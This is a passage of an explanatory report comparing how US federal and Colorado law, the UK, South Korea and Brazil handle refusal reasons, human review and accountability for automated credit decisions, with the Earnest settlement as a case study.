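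A reviewer can also shield a company without being punished. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents could help vendors avoid accountability in a similar way, because it excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors" by users. The vendor could say that it did not expect eight officers to ignore the payslips in front of them.

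That defence should fail, because the AI Act itself warns that people tend to rely too much on automated output, and a vendor can hardly call such reliance unexpected. The draft also counts a doctor's wrong diagnosis as indirect harm from an AI system if the system's incorrect analysis led to it. An officer who confirms a refusal because the system misread a payslip is in much the same position.

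## How the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries assign these duties

American lenders can refuse a loan without anyone reading the application, but they must give the applicant specific reasons. British lenders can often say less about their reasons, but applicants refused automatically can ask for a person to review the case, and regulators can fine the senior manager in charge. The table compares the main rules.

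| Place | What a refused applicant can learn | Whether a person must review | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | The main reasons | No | The lender |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The system's role in the decision, and more on request | On request, if commercially reasonable | The lender and the system's developer |
| United Kingdom | The credit bureau's name, and the logic of automated decisions | On request, if the decision was fully automated | The lender and sometimes a senior manager |
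| South Korea | The result, main criteria and data, on request | The business must arrange human oversight | The business |
| Brazil | The criteria and procedures, on request | No, a machine can do the review | The lender |

### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender usually has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low does not satisfy Regulation B.

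If the applicant at 12% lived in Ohio, the notice might list a debt collection account and high credit card use as the reasons. When the data came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and disclose any score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute a debt that belongs to someone else.

The notice is less useful if the debt is real but the model gives it too much weight. Regulation B's official commentary says a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The applicant would learn that the debt mattered, but not that the bank would have made the loan without it.

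The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't leave out specific reasons because its model is too complicated to explain. In 2023 it said that a lender can't pick the nearest reason from a standard checklist if it isn't the real one. Both circulars were guidance on duties that come from ECOA and Regulation B, so the duties don't depend on whether the bureau, which withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, still stands behind the circulars.

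### Earnest and its drop-down menu

A company can face state legal action over automated lending even if it has no duty to have a human reviewer, as a settlement with the student lender Earnest shows. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and did not admit breaking the law.

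Some of the allegations concern the reasons Earnest gave for refusals. Employees who refused an application by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out education data the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one. An applicant refused because of their school might therefore have been told that their income was too low, and tried to fix the wrong problem.

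Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. This model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and Earnest then sent the case to an employee, whose only role was to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant. According to the attorney general, the employee had no insight into why the credit model had done so.

The attorney general also objected to how the model for refinancing student loans scored applicants. Until September 2017, it based part of the score on their school's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which its former students defaulted on their loans. Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and payment history, but 4% of borrowers from the first nurse's college default and 15% from the second's. If the first nurse gets 30 more points for this and clears the cut-off by 20, the second misses it by 10.

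The attorney general alleged that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects.

Until June 2023, another Earnest rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. Earnest applied it before applicants had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay, so an underwriter who reviewed completed applications would never have seen them.

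Earnest's human reviewers were part of the alleged problem. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but in practice underwriters could override approvals, refusals and prices until 2018. Earnest had no policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice for recording them. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. The attorney general alleged that Earnest then designed a later model at least partly to replicate earlier lending decisions, a practice that can automate the mistakes of a lender's staff.

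### Liability without a duty to review

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for discrimination every year, keep the data and prediction behind each decision, and have methods to check that every reason on every refusal notice is accurate. Staff must be able to report suspected bias without repercussions. Underwriters who use their own judgment need training and controls, but only "to the extent" that Earnest uses such judgment, so the company could comply without any human reviewers.

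The law forbids inaccurate notices, discriminatory refusals and unfair practices, whether a person or a machine produced them. A fully automated lender therefore complies with ECOA if it decides lawfully and gives accurate reasons, while a lender whose officers study each file at length still violates it if they select the wrong reason for a refusal.

The same logic applies to faults unrelated to discrimination. In its 2022 order against Wells Fargo, the CFPB treated the wrongful denials of mortgage help as an unfair practice, without needing a rule about who should have checked the software.

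Applicants can also sue under ECOA for their actual losses and, against a private lender, up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. This puts them in a stronger position than the 400 applicants in the invented European case, many of whom would struggle to show a loss, but they still have to discover the violation.

American law doesn't usually name the manager responsible for a credit model in advance. Regulators can fine or ban bankers for misconduct, but they have to establish who was responsible. The Earnest settlement goes slightly further by requiring the company to appoint a chairperson responsible for an algorithmic oversight team and its testing. The attorney general released Earnest's past and present employees and officers from civil claims over the alleged conduct.

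### The end of the federal effects test

One of the legal grounds for the Earnest case is now weaker. Under disparate impact, also called the effects test, a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2026 the CFPB removed this test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The bureau had never before taken the position that ECOA doesn't allow liability for disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed.

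Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender that used postcodes as a proxy for race would still break the law. But if its model picked up the same pattern without the lender intending it, the lender would now have a much better defence against the federal regulator.

NCLC, a consumer law group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. The rule also gives lenders less reason to compare groups, and without those comparisons proxy bias will probably go unnoticed.

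Lenders would still be unwise to stop testing. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's interpretation. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. States can also use their own laws. Massachusetts claimed that Earnest's use of the school variable violated ECOA and was an unfair practice under state law. The state-law claim doesn't obviously depend on Regulation B.

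### What bank supervisors now expect

Federal guidance on managing models has also become looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had set expectations since 2011. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

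The guidance retains the idea of "effective challenge", in which people examine a model critically. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. This comes closer to a duty to detect malfunctions than anything in ECOA, but it applies to people who examine the model as a whole, not to a loan officer who confirms individual refusals.

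The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that approves too many bad loans clearly creates this risk, but the profit lost by wrongly refusing loans is easier to overlook. The guidance does not cover generative AI, although the regulators still expect banks to control it.

### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado will be the first of the American examples here to give refused borrowers a right to human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, replaced a broader 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It drops the earlier law's requirements for risk management policies and annual impact assessments, according to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*.

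Colorado requires a lender to tell a refused applicant within 30 days what role the system played and how to get more information. An ECOA notice is enough if it also contains everything Colorado requires. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must be trained for the job and have authority to change the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, but they don't need the model's weights. If a system had misread a payslip, a reviewer who followed these rules would open the payslip and probably see the error.

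The same reviewer would have little chance of detecting Equifax's date error, because it left no trace in the file. The right to correct data wouldn't help either, because it expressly excludes scores and predictions.

"Commercially reasonable" could be a large exception, and the people with the smallest loans could have the weakest right to a review. Suppose an hour-long review costs $50. A lender that expects to earn $2,000 on a car loan can easily afford it, but one that expects to earn $30 on a small cash loan may argue that it can't.

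Developers must tell lenders about material updates, meaning those the developer knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to affect the system's results. This is sensible because a lender that knows the date of an update knows when to start looking for odd refusals. But the worst updates may be those the developer wrongly believed would change nothing, and it might not report them.

### Who answers in Colorado, and when

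Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and applicants get no new right to sue. Until 2030, a lender usually gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general thinks can be fixed, unless the lender broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Applicants can still sue under existing anti-discrimination laws, and courts must then divide the fault between the lender and the developer. If an applicant's damages are $10,000 and the developer was 70% at fault, the developer would owe $7,000 and the lender $3,000, unless existing law makes one of them liable for the full amount. A contract can't shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other company, with an exception that protects developers when customers use a system in ways the developers never intended. A large bank, for example, can't make a small software firm pay for the bank's failure to supervise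 its officers.

Colorado's detailed rules were still unfinished when the public hearing opened on 26 October 2026. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) says that one proposed rule would clarify when review is meaningful and commercially reasonable. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require lenders to disclose any risk score that was a principal reason for a refusal, and the personal data behind it. But it would accept "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough statement of reasons. That statement wouldn't tell the applicant at 12% which debt to check unless the lender also explained the score properly.

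AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, says lenders need more time because a human review function requires qualified staff, training and access to the original evidence, and nobody can responsibly build one in a matter of weeks. That is a fair point if the reviews are to be more than a formality. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that this statement doesn't bind the office later.

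California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day but cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A lender can therefore avoid the rules by having such a person review decisions from the start. Colorado has no such blanket exclusion, according to the law firm ZwillGen, though a lender might argue that a system doesn't materially influence decisions if a reviewer independently judges every case.

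California's rules may matter less for loans than they appear to, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by the main federal financial privacy law. That data includes much of what banks hold on applicants.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom used to have the same restriction on automated decisions as the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it from February 2026. A lender can now generally refuse loans automatically without relying on consent, a contract or a specific law. Stricter rules still apply if the lender uses sensitive data, such as health information.

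In return, the lender must give the applicant information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament did not fully define this phrase, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can also specify what does and doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

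The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, looks at what reviewers do in practice. A bank that followed its advice to record every override and test reviewers with misleading data would have some evidence that its staff don't just confirm the computer's results.

This protection has an odd gap. Suppose an analyst reads the whole file for the applicant at 12%, misses that the debt belongs to someone else, and refuses the loan. Because a person was meaningfully involved, the applicant has no right under these provisions to a second review, though they would have had one if the computer had refused the loan alone. The EU's new consumer credit rules avoid this gap because a right to human assessment can apply whenever the lender's assessment involved automated processing.

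British law also lacks a general equivalent of the American duty to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses a loan because of a credit bureau's information must name the bureau, and the applicant can then ask for their file. Someone with an incorrect debt on file can find it by reading the whole report, but might not realise that it caused the refusal.

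### The Consumer Duty and named managers

British financial regulation partly makes up for this by requiring lenders to examine their results. Under the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. They must monitor those outcomes, including whether some groups fare worse than others, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. A bank that took these duties seriously would have a good chance of finding a rule that consistently harmed one group of borrowers.

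The duty also helps with loans that a lender should never have made. FCA rules require lenders to assess whether borrowers can afford to repay, and borrowers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if a lender failed to do so. Commonwealth Bank lent to some customers after recording their rent as $0. Customers like these would have a reason to complain once they had trouble repaying, and hundreds of similar complaints could point to a fault in the calculator. American refusal notices wouldn't reveal this kind of fault, because the bank approved the loans.

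Borrowers can't claim damages in court just because a firm broke the Consumer Duty, but the ombudsman can order compensation. They can also sue under data protection law for unlawful use of their data, or under the Equality Act 2010 for discrimination. The Equality Act covers indirect discrimination, so a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the lender can justify it. Britain still has a version of the test that the CFPB has removed from Regulation B.

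The most distinctive British rules concern individual managers. Each senior manager at a bank has a statement of responsibilities, which the regulators hold. The regulators can fine a manager if the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager was responsible for, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

If the invented bank with the misread payslips were British, the regulators could look up which senior manager was responsible for lending. If the loan officer's email never reached her, they would ask whether she had set up a reliable way for such warnings to reach someone who could stop the system. She might avoid a fine if she had and the junior manager who received the email had ignored the procedure. The regulators would be unlikely to pursue the loan officers.

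Regulators sometimes use this power after technology failures. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620. He had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised an important supplier before its 2018 move to a new computer system, which went badly wrong. The case did not involve credit scoring, and such fines are rare, so it is weak evidence that this power makes managers watch their credit models more closely.

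The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for overall model risk management at banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It asks these banks to consider applying the same controls to important, complex rule-based systems that aren't technically models. The American guidance leaves out many fixed rules, so a faulty traffic light would be more likely to get attention in Britain.

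### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists loan screening as an example of the decisions that can make an AI system "high-impact". Businesses that provide high-impact systems, or services based on them, must arrange for people to manage and supervise those systems. They must also have a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria and the training data, as far as technically feasible.

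The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small by European standards, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A business that neglects human oversight can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. A large bank will probably worry more about its reputation and its financial supervisor than about the fine.

An older Korean law, the Credit Information Act, may be more useful to a refused applicant. People can ask a lender or credit bureau for the result of an automated assessment, its main criteria and the data it used. They can also submit information in their favour, have wrong data corrected and, with some exceptions, ask for a new calculation. If the applicant with the 12% estimate proved that the debt belonged to someone else, the new estimate would be 6%. But recalculating wouldn't help if the model gave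 a genuine €40 debt too much weight, because the model would repeat the mistake.

Brazil gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, including decisions about their credit profile, but the reviewer can be another machine. Brazil's congress had voted to require a human reviewer, and the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. Automated review is probably a much weaker protection for an applicant whose severance payment the system ignores. However, an independently written program could catch a coding error that no loan officer would see, though the review is worthless if the lender runs the same program again.

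If a Brazilian company refuses to explain its criteria because they are trade secrets, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination, which could expose proxy bias.

### Which faults each approach would expose

The table shows which approach gives someone the best chance of noticing each kind of fault. It assumes that lenders follow the rules.

| Fault | Specific reasons for refusal | Human review on request | Managers accountable for results |
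|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's debt on file | Good chance | Good chance, with the original documents | Poor chance if it affects few people |
| Wrong date in the scoring code | Poor chance | Poor chance | Good chance if the bank reruns cases |
| Severance payment ignored | Good chance if the notice says "no income" | Good chance | Poor chance if such cases are rare |
| Model out of date | Almost none | Poor chance | Good chance, after a delay |
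| Postcode that works against immigrants | Poor chance | Poor chance | Good chance if the bank compares groups |
| Loans that people can't afford | None | None | Good chance, especially with complaints |

Regulation B contains one check on outdated models, but it applies only to scoring systems that use age as a factor. Lenders must regularly revalidate these systems and adjust them if necessary.

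Giving accurate reasons for a refusal is probably the least expensive protection against mistakes about an individual. Every refused applicant receives them, including those who would never think to ask for a review, and applicants often know things that no reviewer does. If all 400 people with misread payslips got a letter that gave their income as €640 a month, someone would almost certainly complain. If only 2% of them asked for a human review, the bank would conduct eight reviews, and different officers might treat each error as an isolated mistake.

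The reasons a lender gives are reliable only if the lender is honest and competent, though, as the Earnest allegations illustrate. An applicant can't tell when a lender has chosen "insufficient income" because the real reason wasn't on its menu. A reviewer might be able to, but only if they can see what the model used.

Holding a bank manager accountable gives them a reason to connect the complaints and stop the system. It could also encourage managers to collect paperwork showing that they took reasonable steps, without finding out whether their reviewers would catch an incorrect income figure.
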